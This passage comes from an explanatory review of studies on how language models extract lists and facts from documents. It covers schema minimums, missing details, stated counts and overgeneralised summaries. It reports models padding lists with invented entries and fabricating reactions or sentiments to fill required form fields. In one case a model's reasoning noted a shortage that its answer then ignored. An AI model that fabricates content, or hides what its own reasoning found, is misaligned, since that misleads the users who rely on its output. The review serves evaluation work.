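For Gemma, the line almost cancelled the effect of the minimum and had no downside. Qwen3.5-27B kept padding its lists despite the line. Olmo padded much less, but the share of true items it left out tripled. Developers would need to test the line on the model they use and count both missing and extra items.

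Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum reduced the share of overlong lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used the option and still padded more than 80% of their lists. Ministral 3 14B used it readily, and only 24.3% of its lists were too long. However, it left out 29.4% of the true items, compared with 6.9% when the prompt gave no count.

Phrases and schema lines that limit the list's length gave mixed results. Asking for "up to k" items produced more lists that were too long than giving no count. The models treated the limit as a target, shortening their longest lists and lengthening some short ones. Setting a maximum in the schema barely changed the rate of overlong lists and increased omissions. Some of those omissions result from obeying the limit, since a model that can list only three of a document's five items has to leave two out.

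Limiting the number of entries can help more when models list far too many. When Qian capped the list of vulnerabilities at three, the share of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's entries that were correct rose from 6.0% to 38.1%. But a score that averages performance over reports rose only from 0.219 to 0.226, so the cap removed many wrong entries without making the model much better at choosing the right ones.

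Enforcing a minimum left out 8.6% of true items, the fewest of any condition, because a model that has to keep writing picks up some items it would otherwise have missed. A tester might accept the extra entries that a minimum produces if a person will review the list and missing an item would be a serious problem. On a measure that weighs extra and missing entries equally, "up to k" did best, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.53 with no count and 0.50 with an enforced minimum.

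### Asking again and thinking first

Some software checks a model's reply against the schema and, if the reply fails, sends it back with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once for every list that had fewer items than the minimum shown to the model. Most of those lists were short because the document itself had too few items. For these documents, 10.0% of Qwen3.5-9B's lists were too long before the retry and 69.0% were too long after it. Kimi K3's share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%, and Gemma 4 31B's rose from 11.2% to 44.0%. In another 30% of cases, Gemma's reply stated that the list was short. The increases are not surprising, since the error message repeats the minimum, but they show that an automatic retry can turn a correct answer into a wrong one without anyone noticing. Nobody has yet tested an error message that also says fewer items are fine.

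Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This helped models repeat altered quotations in the older PaLM tests, but it made Qwen3.5-9B worse in Barali and Paudel's tests. When a minimum was shown, the model's rate of overlong lists rose from 43–47% to 81–83% over three runs. Gemma's rate rose only from 61.8% to 66.1%. In nearly nine in ten of Qwen3.5-9B's padded answers, the reasoning contained a phrase saying that the document had too few items. The model apparently padded these lists even though its reasoning had identified the shortage, but Barali and Paudel searched for such phrases by program and did not read the reasoning themselves.

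### Long lists that stop early

Barali and Paudel's documents had at most six items, so their omission rates are weak evidence about long lists. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including invoices, tax forms and investment funds' lists of holdings. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, the top-ranked system.

The scoring separates missing records from extra ones. A program pairs each record in the answer with the expected record it matches best. It then calculates precision, the share of returned values that are correct, and recall, the share of expected values that the system returned correctly. A missing record lowers only recall and an extra record lowers only precision, so a large gap between the two scores shows which fault is more common.

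These are the results for six of the systems. The last column is F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| System | Precision, over 50 pages | Recall, over 50 pages | F1, tables over 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.7% | 26.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 71.2% | 33.7% | 7.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
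| Reducto Deep Extract | 92.0% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 94.3% | 94.5% | 95.9% |

Most of what Gemini 3.5 Flash returned from long documents was correct, but it returned only about a quarter of the expected values, even though its prompt told it to list every row. On documents of up to 10 pages, its precision and recall were both about 88%, so it could do the task when the list was short.

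Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano had to write the whole answer in one reply. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, programs in which a model can inspect files and run its own code over many steps. Their prompt recommended writing a script to read large tables, and a script doesn't start missing rows after the first few hundred. The comparison therefore reflects ways of working as much as the models themselves. LlamaIndex's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the ranking, but the single-reply models omitted records whichever product ranked first.

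Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues attribute the missing records to limits on how much a system can process in one pass. A separate benchmark from Contextual AI, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), points more specifically to the length of the answer. Credit agreements were the longest of its 35 documents, yet they had the highest pass rate. The amount of output and the number of schema fields predicted failure better than document length did. This fits the models' failure to copy the long lists of decimal numbers into code, where the text was short but the answer had to be long.

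### Is padding just obedience?

A developer who writes "minItems": 3 has asked for at least three entries, so one could reasonably object that a model that returns three has followed the schema and that any fault lies with the schema itself.

Barali and Paudel agree that when a document has one request, a model can't obey both "List all the requests" and a minimum of three without writing something false or adding a placeholder. But they decided before the main experiment that the instruction should take priority, because it concerns the document at hand, while whoever wrote the schema hadn't seen it. They also argue that a short list is still correct data, and that if the minimum took priority, even invented entries would count as good answers. Their measurement of how much longer the lists become holds either way, and the choice affects only whether to call the result a "failure".

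Three comparisons in the experiment show what causes the extra entries:

- **A maximum in place of the minimum.** The two prompts differ by one keyword, but a maximum hardly changed the share of overlong lists. Neither the schema nor the mere presence of a number explains the padding.
- **Documents with enough items.** A shown minimum did not lengthen lists when the document already had k items or more. It had an effect only where there were places that no true item could fill.
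- **Permission to stop.** Seven of the eight models wrote shorter lists when the prompt said that fewer items were fine, so most of them can stop early.

These comparisons show that the minimum causes the padding, but they don't refute the objection, because a model that follows instructions would behave the same way in all three.

The "N/A" condition is a better test because it lets a model satisfy the schema without writing anything false. If models padded lists only to satisfy the schema, padding in this condition should fall back to the rate seen with no required count. It fell well below that rate for Ministral 3 14B but stayed 7 to 21 percentage points above it for the other five models with at least 9 billion parameters. The schema requirement therefore seems to explain much of the padding in these models, but not all of it. The rest may come from the enforcement software, which can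 distort a model's output, or from a tendency to fill lists with whatever text is available.

The explanation makes little difference to someone who uses the list. A household budget program that imports "GRAND TOTAL" as a purchase will count the money twice, whether or not the model was following instructions. The simplest remedy, which follows from the objection, is to leave the minimum out of the schema when the document determines how many items there are.

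### Stated counts and closed models

A prompt can also state as fact how many items a document contains. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six closed models (available only through their developers' services) 123 short passages from essays by learners of English. Each passage had three to seven grammatical errors, which the models had to list. Some prompts said the passage contained exactly two more errors than it did, and others said two fewer.

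The stated number therefore differed by four between the high and low prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high prompt, or 82% to 94% of that difference. Psychologists call a similar pull towards a stated number "anchoring". Yang uses the word only to describe the behaviour, since the models might equally be following an instruction or trusting the user.

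In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no count. When told there were six, it reported that error and added five supposed errors that the answer key did not support, four of them about spaces before punctuation marks. It still missed the other three real errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported fewer errors when given a low number. It reported 11 in another passage with four, but only two when told there were two.

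The counts reported by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by only about 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. But both models reported two or three too few errors on average under every prompt, so the small changes could reflect a general tendency to underreport rather than resistance.

Yang's results also show why a tester shouldn't judge a list by its length. On 83 of the passages, Yang compared prompts that didn't give the number of errors with prompts that gave the true number. Giving the true number raised the score for reporting the right number of errors by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for correcting the right errors by only 0.04.

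These experiments don't show how closed models respond to a minimum in a schema, because a user who says a text has six errors is giving the model information, even if it is wrong, while a schema only describes the shape of the answer. Barali and Paudel ran no closed models, and they excluded Claude in particular because a Claude model had helped prepare the answer lists. So GPT, Claude and Gemini models remain untested on schema minimums that exceed a known number of real items.

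The nearest evidence suggests that some closed models may pad less than the open-weight ones. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, and GPT-5.5 invented entries for a list with a minimum length in only 3 of 20 trials. But the open-weight models padded mainly with text borrowed from the document, and Usman's documents had no relevant text to borrow. In Qian's audit, which set no minimum, 99.7% of the wrong vulnerabilities listed by the newer GPT-6.1-Sol appeared somewhere in the reports. Anyone with access to these closed models could run six of Barali and Paudel's eight conditions on them, because those six need no enforcement software.

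## What do models write when the requested detail is missing?

A question or form may require a detail that the document doesn't contain, such as the donor of the museum's sewing machine. Two studies from July 2026 tested this. In one, most models invented an answer almost every time. In the other, five models gave 5,760 answers without inventing anything. Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The requested detail and whether the answer format allows "not stated" probably matter too.

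### Questions with no answer

A question is unanswerable by construction when the tester builds the document so that the requested information is absent. Any specific answer is then unsupported, and a program can often score it without a human judge. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, starts with a database of made-up facts and uses templates to turn them into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database holds every fact in the documents, so it also shows which facts they lack. Roig uses this to write two kinds of unanswerable question:

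- **Absent entity:** The question concerns a name from the same pool as all the others, but no document mentions it. The correct answer is "Unknown".
- **Absent field:** The question asks for an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct answer is "N/A".

A model could get a perfect score on these questions by declining to answer anything at all. The test therefore needs matching questions whose answers are in the documents. In a larger study of 35 open-weight models, Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, reports both scores. These are results for four of the models with about 32,000 tokens of documents, each at the settings that suited it best:

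| Model | Answer present: correct | Answer absent: invented |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but Llama invented answers to half of the unanswerable questions and GLM 4.5 Air to one in thirty. A test with only answerable questions would not have shown this difference. Across all 35 models, the median invention rate was about 25%, and GLM 4.5 had the lowest. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a software vendor, and tested no closed models.

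### A post with no replies

The main test in Usman's PhantomFill used 40 made-up social-media posts on subjects such as health, city policy and parenting. Each post came with engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Usman asked 13 models about the public reaction and changed only the format of the answer:

- **Free prose:** The model writes two to four sentences.
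- **Form with a way out:** The model fills in a JSON form in which every field accepts either "insufficient evidence" or an empty value.
- **Form with required fields:** The model has to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction. No field has an option for missing evidence.

The table shows the percentage of answers with invented content. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two for Opus 4.8's forms, which come from 53.

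| Model | Free prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
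| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5's answers changed the most between formats. It invented a reaction in one of its 40 prose answers, in none of the forms that let it opt out, and in all 40 forms with required fields. In one of those 40 forms, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies that did not exist. Its prose answers show that it could tell the replies were missing, so the required fields changed only what it reported.

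Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination fits GPT-5.5 well, but not most of the open-weight models. Eight of those nine models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form had little room to raise the rate.

Haiku's rate in the last column is 0% because it refused the form all 40 times, explaining in prose why it couldn't complete the fields. Opus refused 39 of its 53 forms, invented content in about seven, and returned valid JSON without inventing anything in the rest. Software that expects JSON will treat a prose refusal as an error. Only GPT-5.5, on the form with a way out, avoided both inventions and broken forms.

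Haiku was less reliable when the form let it answer "insufficient evidence." Without that option, it refused to fill in the form and invented nothing, but when the option was available, it filled in the form and invented content 58% of the time.

### Why didn't more models take the way out?

In PhantomFill's table, eight of the nine open-weight models invented content in at least 92% of their forms. Gemma 4 26B was the exception and invented nothing in 40% of its forms, although the abstract states that all nine models ignored the "insufficient evidence" option.

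Perhaps the models overlooked the option, or would have refused in prose if they could. Usman therefore reran five open-weight models with software that enforced the schema, as in the tests of minimum list lengths. The models could still choose "insufficient evidence" for sentiment and leave the themes and the reaction empty, but they never did, and all 200 forms contained invented details. They did decline 12 times to rate the level of controversy, a fourth field.

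Usman thinks this means the models avoid the option wherever using it would leave them without an answer. A simpler explanation is that the models may have found sentiment easier to guess than how divided people were, because a post's topic and its thousands of likes suggest more about sentiment. The 12 uses show that two of the models could write "insufficient evidence", but not why they wrote it only there.

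Usman also tried telling the models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. When the output had required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5 or three of the open-weight models, in ten trials each. But Phi-4 went from inventing content every time to leaving every field empty.

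PhantomFill's score also gives faults of different severity equal weight as fabrication. Likes are some evidence of approval, so a model that writes "positive" has over-extended the data, while a model that quotes a reply nobody wrote has invented a detail.

### Calls that nobody transcribed

In PhantomFill's second test, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models read 20 customer-support tickets. Each ticket gave details such as the priority, the length of the call and the number of earlier contacts, but instead of the customer's words, it had only a note that nobody had transcribed the audio. The form had fields for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote.

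GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with a way out, and it invented something in every form with required fields. Its results for the individual fields were very different:

| Field | What the model could enter | Forms with an invention |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | One choice from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | A list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Any text | 0 of 20 |

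The 100% score therefore comes from the sentiment field. For instance, GPT-5.5 chose "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. In the quote field, it wrote that no quote was available. It invented no quotes in this test, although PhantomFill's abstract says the model makes up customer quotes. Unlike a text field, a fixed list has no room for a disclaimer, so Usman recommends adding a value for missing evidence to every required list of choices. Most of the open-weight models would probably not use that value.

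The Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format. Haiku and Sonnet replied in prose all 20 times, declining to fill in the required form. Opus returned JSON that software could read, but with its own fields, one marking the data as insufficient and another giving the reason. When the tickets included the transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly in all 20 cases, so the Claude models were reacting to the missing transcript, not refusing such forms in general.

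Sonnet invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of the required forms about posts but never invented a customer's reaction in the forms about tickets. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing a particular person's words more than describing a crowd. Another possible reason is that the ticket form asks for a verbatim quote, which makes the missing evidence hard to overlook.

Usman ran the four closed models through Codex and Claude Code, which may add their own instructions to the prompt. Usman expects such instructions to reduce the effect of the format, but they could also increase it, for example by telling the model to return exactly the format the user requests.

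### An invented universe

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, describes the study that found no inventions, called VeyraBench. Its document, the Book of Veyra, lists 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures with details such as founding years and discoverers. A program generated the text from tables of syllables and numbers, without using a language model. No model could have learned these facts in training, so correct answers had to come from the context. The test has three kinds of question:

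- **Recall:** The question asks for a stated fact, such as the name of the star in the Flasb system.
- **False premise:** The question contains a mistake. One says that the star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometres wide and asks whether that is right, when the book gives 412.
- **Absent fact:** The question asks for something the book never states about that system, guild or creature.

A false-premise question can be answered, because the document contains the true figure. The model should correct the mistake, but it may instead agree with it or decline to answer.

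Eliav cut the book to six lengths, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and laid out the same facts as plain text, flowing prose, a table, and Markdown, a simple markup with headings and bullet points. Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at all six lengths, but tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, only up to 128,000 tokens because they have smaller context limits. At each length, every model received 20 questions of each kind in each layout, three times over.

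None of the 5,760 answers to absent-fact questions contained an invented detail, though the true rate may still be above zero. The models also rarely agreed with false premises. Eliav found 19 such answers, with no more than 5 out of 60 for any combination of model, length and layout.

Declining to answer was much more common. The table shows how often each model declined a false-premise question.

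| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

These refusals are errors, since the correct figure was in the text. Eliav says they rise sharply as each model approaches its context limit. Haiku fits that description best. Qwen 35B's rate rose only to 15%, Gemini's fell at the greatest length, and 512,000 tokens was not obviously close to Sonnet 5's stated limit of a million.

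### Were the models just declining everything?

Eliav points out that zero invented answers doesn't by itself show whether a model checked for the fact or declined without checking. The recall questions help show which it did. Up to 64,000 tokens, models answered 98% to 100% of them correctly and invented nothing, so they were distinguishing facts that were present from facts that were missing.

At 128,000 tokens, Haiku declined nine in ten false-premise questions. It wasn't declining everything, since it still answered 82% to 87% of the recall questions correctly in three of the layouts, though only 38% in plain text. Sonnet 5's results at 512,000 tokens are harder to interpret. With the Markdown layout, its recall fell to 67%, and three quarters of its wrong answers were just "insufficient information". Some of its correct refusals on absent facts may have come from the same tendency to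 give that answer even when the fact was present.

In Roig's larger study, by contrast, models invented more when the documents were longer. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of the unanswerable questions with 32,000 tokens of documents and to 70% with 200,000. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers to at least 10%. Testers can therefore learn little about how a model handles long documents from a test on short ones, and they could miss a model's main problem if they count only inventions or only refusals.

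### Why one study found inventions and the other didn't

Differences between models explain part of the contrast. In PhantomFill's prose answers, the rate of invention ranged from 0% for Opus to 100% for three of the small models. The open models in VeyraBench all had at least 27 billion parameters, and the sizes of its closed models are not public. But Haiku 4.5 invented a reaction in 55% of its prose answers about posts and nothing in VeyraBench.

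The most likely reason is that the questions asked for different kinds of answer. A question about public reaction calls for a judgement, and a model can base a guess on the post and its likes. The Book of Veyra gives no hint of a fact it doesn't state, so a model would have to make one up. Haiku's results on the untranscribed calls only partly support this explanation, because the tickets also contained clues and Haiku still invented nothing. Nobody has asked the same models both kinds of question with everything else held equal.

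Models can invent details even when asked plain factual questions. Roig's questions also ask for specific facts from made-up documents, and most of the open-weight models invented some. The wording may be part of the reason, because Roig adds format instructions such as "Reply with only the number". A model that takes such an instruction literally can't say that the number is missing, even though the scoring accepts "N/A".

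For GPT-5.5, the clearest difference between VeyraBench and PhantomFill's form test is the answer format. VeyraBench counted declining as correct when the requested fact was absent, while PhantomFill's required form had no place for that honest answer. VeyraBench is therefore closer to PhantomFill's prose test, in which GPT-5.5 and Opus invented almost nothing. The headline figures of 100% and 0% come from tests that differ in whether the model could decline.

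Whether the prompts allowed models to decline is harder to compare, because neither paper prints its prompts in full. Sonnet 5 may have repeated "insufficient information" because VeyraBench's prompt offered that phrase. Eliav and Usman have both released their test programs, so anyone repeating the comparison can check the prompts.

A prompt can also permit abstention without the researchers noticing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models, labels one of its prompts as having no cue to abstain. But every prompt, including that one, ends with a JSON format in which the model sets its decision to "answer" or "abstain". The other prompt adds a sentence telling the model to abstain if the context lacks enough information. Because both prompts allow the model to abstain, comparing them measures the effect of stating that permission explicitly.

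The rate of invented answers also depends on which questions are asked. In Roig's first study, Qwen3 Next 80B invented answers to 40.9% of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens. In the larger study, its lowest rate at that length was 7.0%. The 40.9% figure comes from only about 11 questions, each repeated eight times, so a few that were unusually easy or hard for the model could change it a lot. GLM 4.5 scored 0% on the same small set and 1.2% at best on the larger one.

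### When the attachment never arrives

Users sometimes refer to a file or image they forgot to attach. A tester can reproduce this by deleting the material and keeping the question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *AbstentionBench*, using mathematics and science problems that give some background and then ask a question. They kept the originals as the answerable version and removed the background from a copy. A model given the copy should point out that the information is missing.

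These problems are part of a collection of 20 datasets, many of which are unrelated to documents. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often each withheld a definite answer when it should have. Larger Llama models did hardly better than small ones.

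Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to write out their reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They often made up the missing background and used it to solve the problem. Giving them more room to reason raised their accuracy on answerable problems but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

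Written reasoning sometimes contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to indicate when it isn't. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly when it padded its lists.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards are responsible. Training for reasoning usually rewards correct final answers to problems that have them, so a model gets no practice in abstaining. Across models saved at successive stages of training, abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. That supports their explanation, although the main comparison covers only two pairs of models. The language model that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the scoring was also imperfect.

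Newer models may be less likely to invent missing details. In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and declined to describe the missing replies in 39 of its 40 prose answers. This shows that a reasoning model can decline reliably, but Usman did not run it at lower effort, so the effect of the reasoning is unknown.

In AbstentionBench, adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that described when to abstain also helped. Both ordinary and reasoning models, answering in free text, abstained more often on unanswerable questions, without a significant rise in needless abstentions. In PhantomFill, a similar instruction had no effect on most models when the form had required fields, so developers who tell a model it may decline should also include a way to decline in the form.

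## When does a restatement say more than the data support?

A model can overstate a document by presenting one trial's result as a general truth, or one month's rise as a trend. In a 2025 test, some models broadened the conclusions of more than 60% of medical abstracts, and most models did worse when the prompt asked them to avoid inaccuracies. Staying closer to the source's wording makes answers more faithful but can make them harder to read.

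### From copying to generalising

Suppose the museum also keeps visitor figures:

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 400 | 500 |
| Children among them | 100 | 150 |

Each of these sentences moves a step further from the figures:

| Step | Sentence | What it needs besides the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | "Visitors: May 400, June 500" | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | "In June the museum had 500 visitors, 150 of them children." | Knowledge of the language |
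| Calculation | "Visitor numbers rose by 25% from May to June." | Arithmetic |
| Safe inference | "The museum was open on at least one day in each month." | An assumption that few people would dispute |
| Judgement | "Visitor numbers rose sharply in June." | A standard for "sharply" |
| Unsupported generalisation | "The museum attracts more families in summer." | Evidence from other years, and about families |

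The last sentence is an over-extension. The present tense in "attracts" makes this a standing fact, but two months of data can't show what happens every summer. The children may also have come with their schools. Recommending hiring more staff for June would go even further beyond the data, since the figures don't show whether the museum was short of staff.

The word "sharply" is harder to judge. A rise of a quarter in one month sounds large, but the table doesn't show how much visitor numbers usually vary.

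### Errors in descriptions of data

Researchers call describing structured data in prose "data-to-text generation". Kasner and Dušek built a test of it in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), using facts from Wikidata (a public database), ice hockey results, phone specifications, weather forecasts and chart data. The test has no reference answers, so scorers compare each text with the data and mark the words that are wrong.

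*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) reports that 76% to 86% of the texts by the open models in that early study had at least one error. Those 7-billion-parameter models are now obsolete, and Song and colleagues repeated the test on newer ones with the same kinds of error label. Their instructions to scorers include an example in which the data give only an actor's name, occupation and birth date (18 January 1981), but the text says she was born in 1991 and "used to be a popular Indian television actor".

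- **Incorrect:** "1991" contradicts the data.
- **Not checkable:** "Popular" and "Indian" may be true, but the data don't mention popularity or nationality.
- **Misleading:** "Used to be" suggests that she has died.
- **Other:** The text ends with a needless remark about where the data came from.

Scorers ignore omissions and reasonable rounding. The table shows the average number of errors per text, with GPT-5.1 as the scorer and 100 texts for each kind of data.

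| Data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Ice hockey results | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Phone specifications | 1.22 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Chart figures | 2.11 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Weather forecasts | 6.10 | 2.53 | 0.76 |

GPT-4.1 made at least one error in 11% of its Wikidata texts and 26% of its hockey reports, and Qwen3-32B did so in 33% and 47%. These rates are much lower than the 2024 rates, but the 2024 rates covered all five kinds of data and came from different scorers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the leading models of late 2026.

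Larger models contradicted the data much less often, but they still added claims that couldn't be checked against it. From the smaller to the larger Qwen model, incorrect facts fell from 1.54 to 0.50 per text, while uncheckable claims fell only from 0.53 to 0.35. GPT-4.1's hockey reports averaged 0.01 incorrect facts and 0.36 uncheckable claims each.

Weather forecasts were especially difficult because the model had to reduce many readings to a few sentences. In one example, the data gave a forecast of 7.77°C for midday on 3 January and 7.46°C for six that evening. A small model that Song and colleagues trained for the task wrote that the temperature would be 7.77°C on the 3rd and 7.46°C the following day. The first claim is an over-extension, because it applies a figure for one moment to a whole day. The second puts a reading on the wrong day.

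### Misread or imported?

To reduce such errors, a developer needs to know whether the model misread the document or brought in a fact from outside. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined this in news summaries written by models from 2023 and 2024. They classified by hand 100 statements that an automatic check had marked as unsupported. In 83, the model had misread the story, often by naming the wrong person or action. In the other 17, it had introduced an outside fact.

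The split is often a useful rough guide, but the sample is small. Even if the 100 statements were a random sample, the true share of outside facts could be anywhere from about 11% to 26%. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 outside facts. When Ravichander and colleagues classified 50 more of OLMo's errors, 46% were outside facts, so the split depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

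The type of error also depends on the task. When models simplified texts instead of summarising them, 49 of 100 unsupported statements contained inserted information and 49 contained a substitution, though one statement could have both. Another 7 had a deletion that created an unsupported claim. Deleting even one word can easily over-extend a source, as when "the drug helped adults" becomes "the drug helped".

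Ravichander and colleagues also discarded statements when it was unclear whether the text supported them. That makes the classification more reliable, but it removes cases in the middle of the scale, such as "rose sharply".

### Where careful annotators disagree

Song and colleagues kept the unclear cases. Three of the researchers, all experienced in the field, marked errors in 240 texts. They measured their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha for the number of errors in each text was 0.55 for incorrect facts, 0.53 for uncheckable claims and 0.03 for misleading claims. Misleading claims were rare in these texts, which makes agreement harder to measure, but the annotators clearly did not share a standard for them.

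Language models also labelled the same 48 weather texts differently. GPT-5.1 marked 20 passages as uncheckable and 7 as misleading, while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 1 as uncheckable and 57 as misleading. A rate of "misleading" statements therefore means little without examples of what the scorer counted as misleading.

A tester can look for specific changes in wording instead of judging whether a sentence misleads. This rule is easier to apply, but it also flags harmless changes.

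### Summaries broader than the research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, used such a rule. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They classed a text as generalised if any of its statements about results had one of these features:

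- **A generic claim:** The statement covers a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **The present tense:** Researchers wrote that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- **A recommendation:** Researchers wrote that their results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for certain patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it "should be considered" as a preferred diet.

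For 100 medical abstracts, the table shows how many summaries were generalised when the abstract was not. Twenty of the abstracts were already generalised, so the highest possible count is 80.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | – | – |
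| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Across the study, asking models to avoid inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a generalised summary, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction doesn't mention scope, so a model may treat "does not increase" as accurate and drop the past tense. Longer summaries could also explain part of the effect, because a single broad sentence makes a summary count as generalised.

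Setting the randomness in the model's choice of words to the minimum also reduced the odds of a generalised summary, by 76% compared with a common higher setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so brevity alone doesn't force a writer to generalise. Press officers writing for the public might have generalised more than these experts did.

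These figures measure broader wording, which is not always false. Many editors would accept the change of tense in the coffee example, but other changes are serious. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the dose, the period and the comparison. The scoring gives this change the same weight as the change of tense. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that some generalisations are justified, but they use the source as the standard because the user asked only for a summary.

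Outside responses to the study were mixed. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls it careful but advises some skepticism about its conclusions and notes that its definition of overgeneralisation is very specific. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, the expert Rollwage suggests that a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

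Background knowledge may also lead a model to accept broad claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret generic claims. In that study, DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge or scientific consensus. Even a well-established claim can make a summary unfaithful if the source doesn't support it.

### Too bold or too cautious

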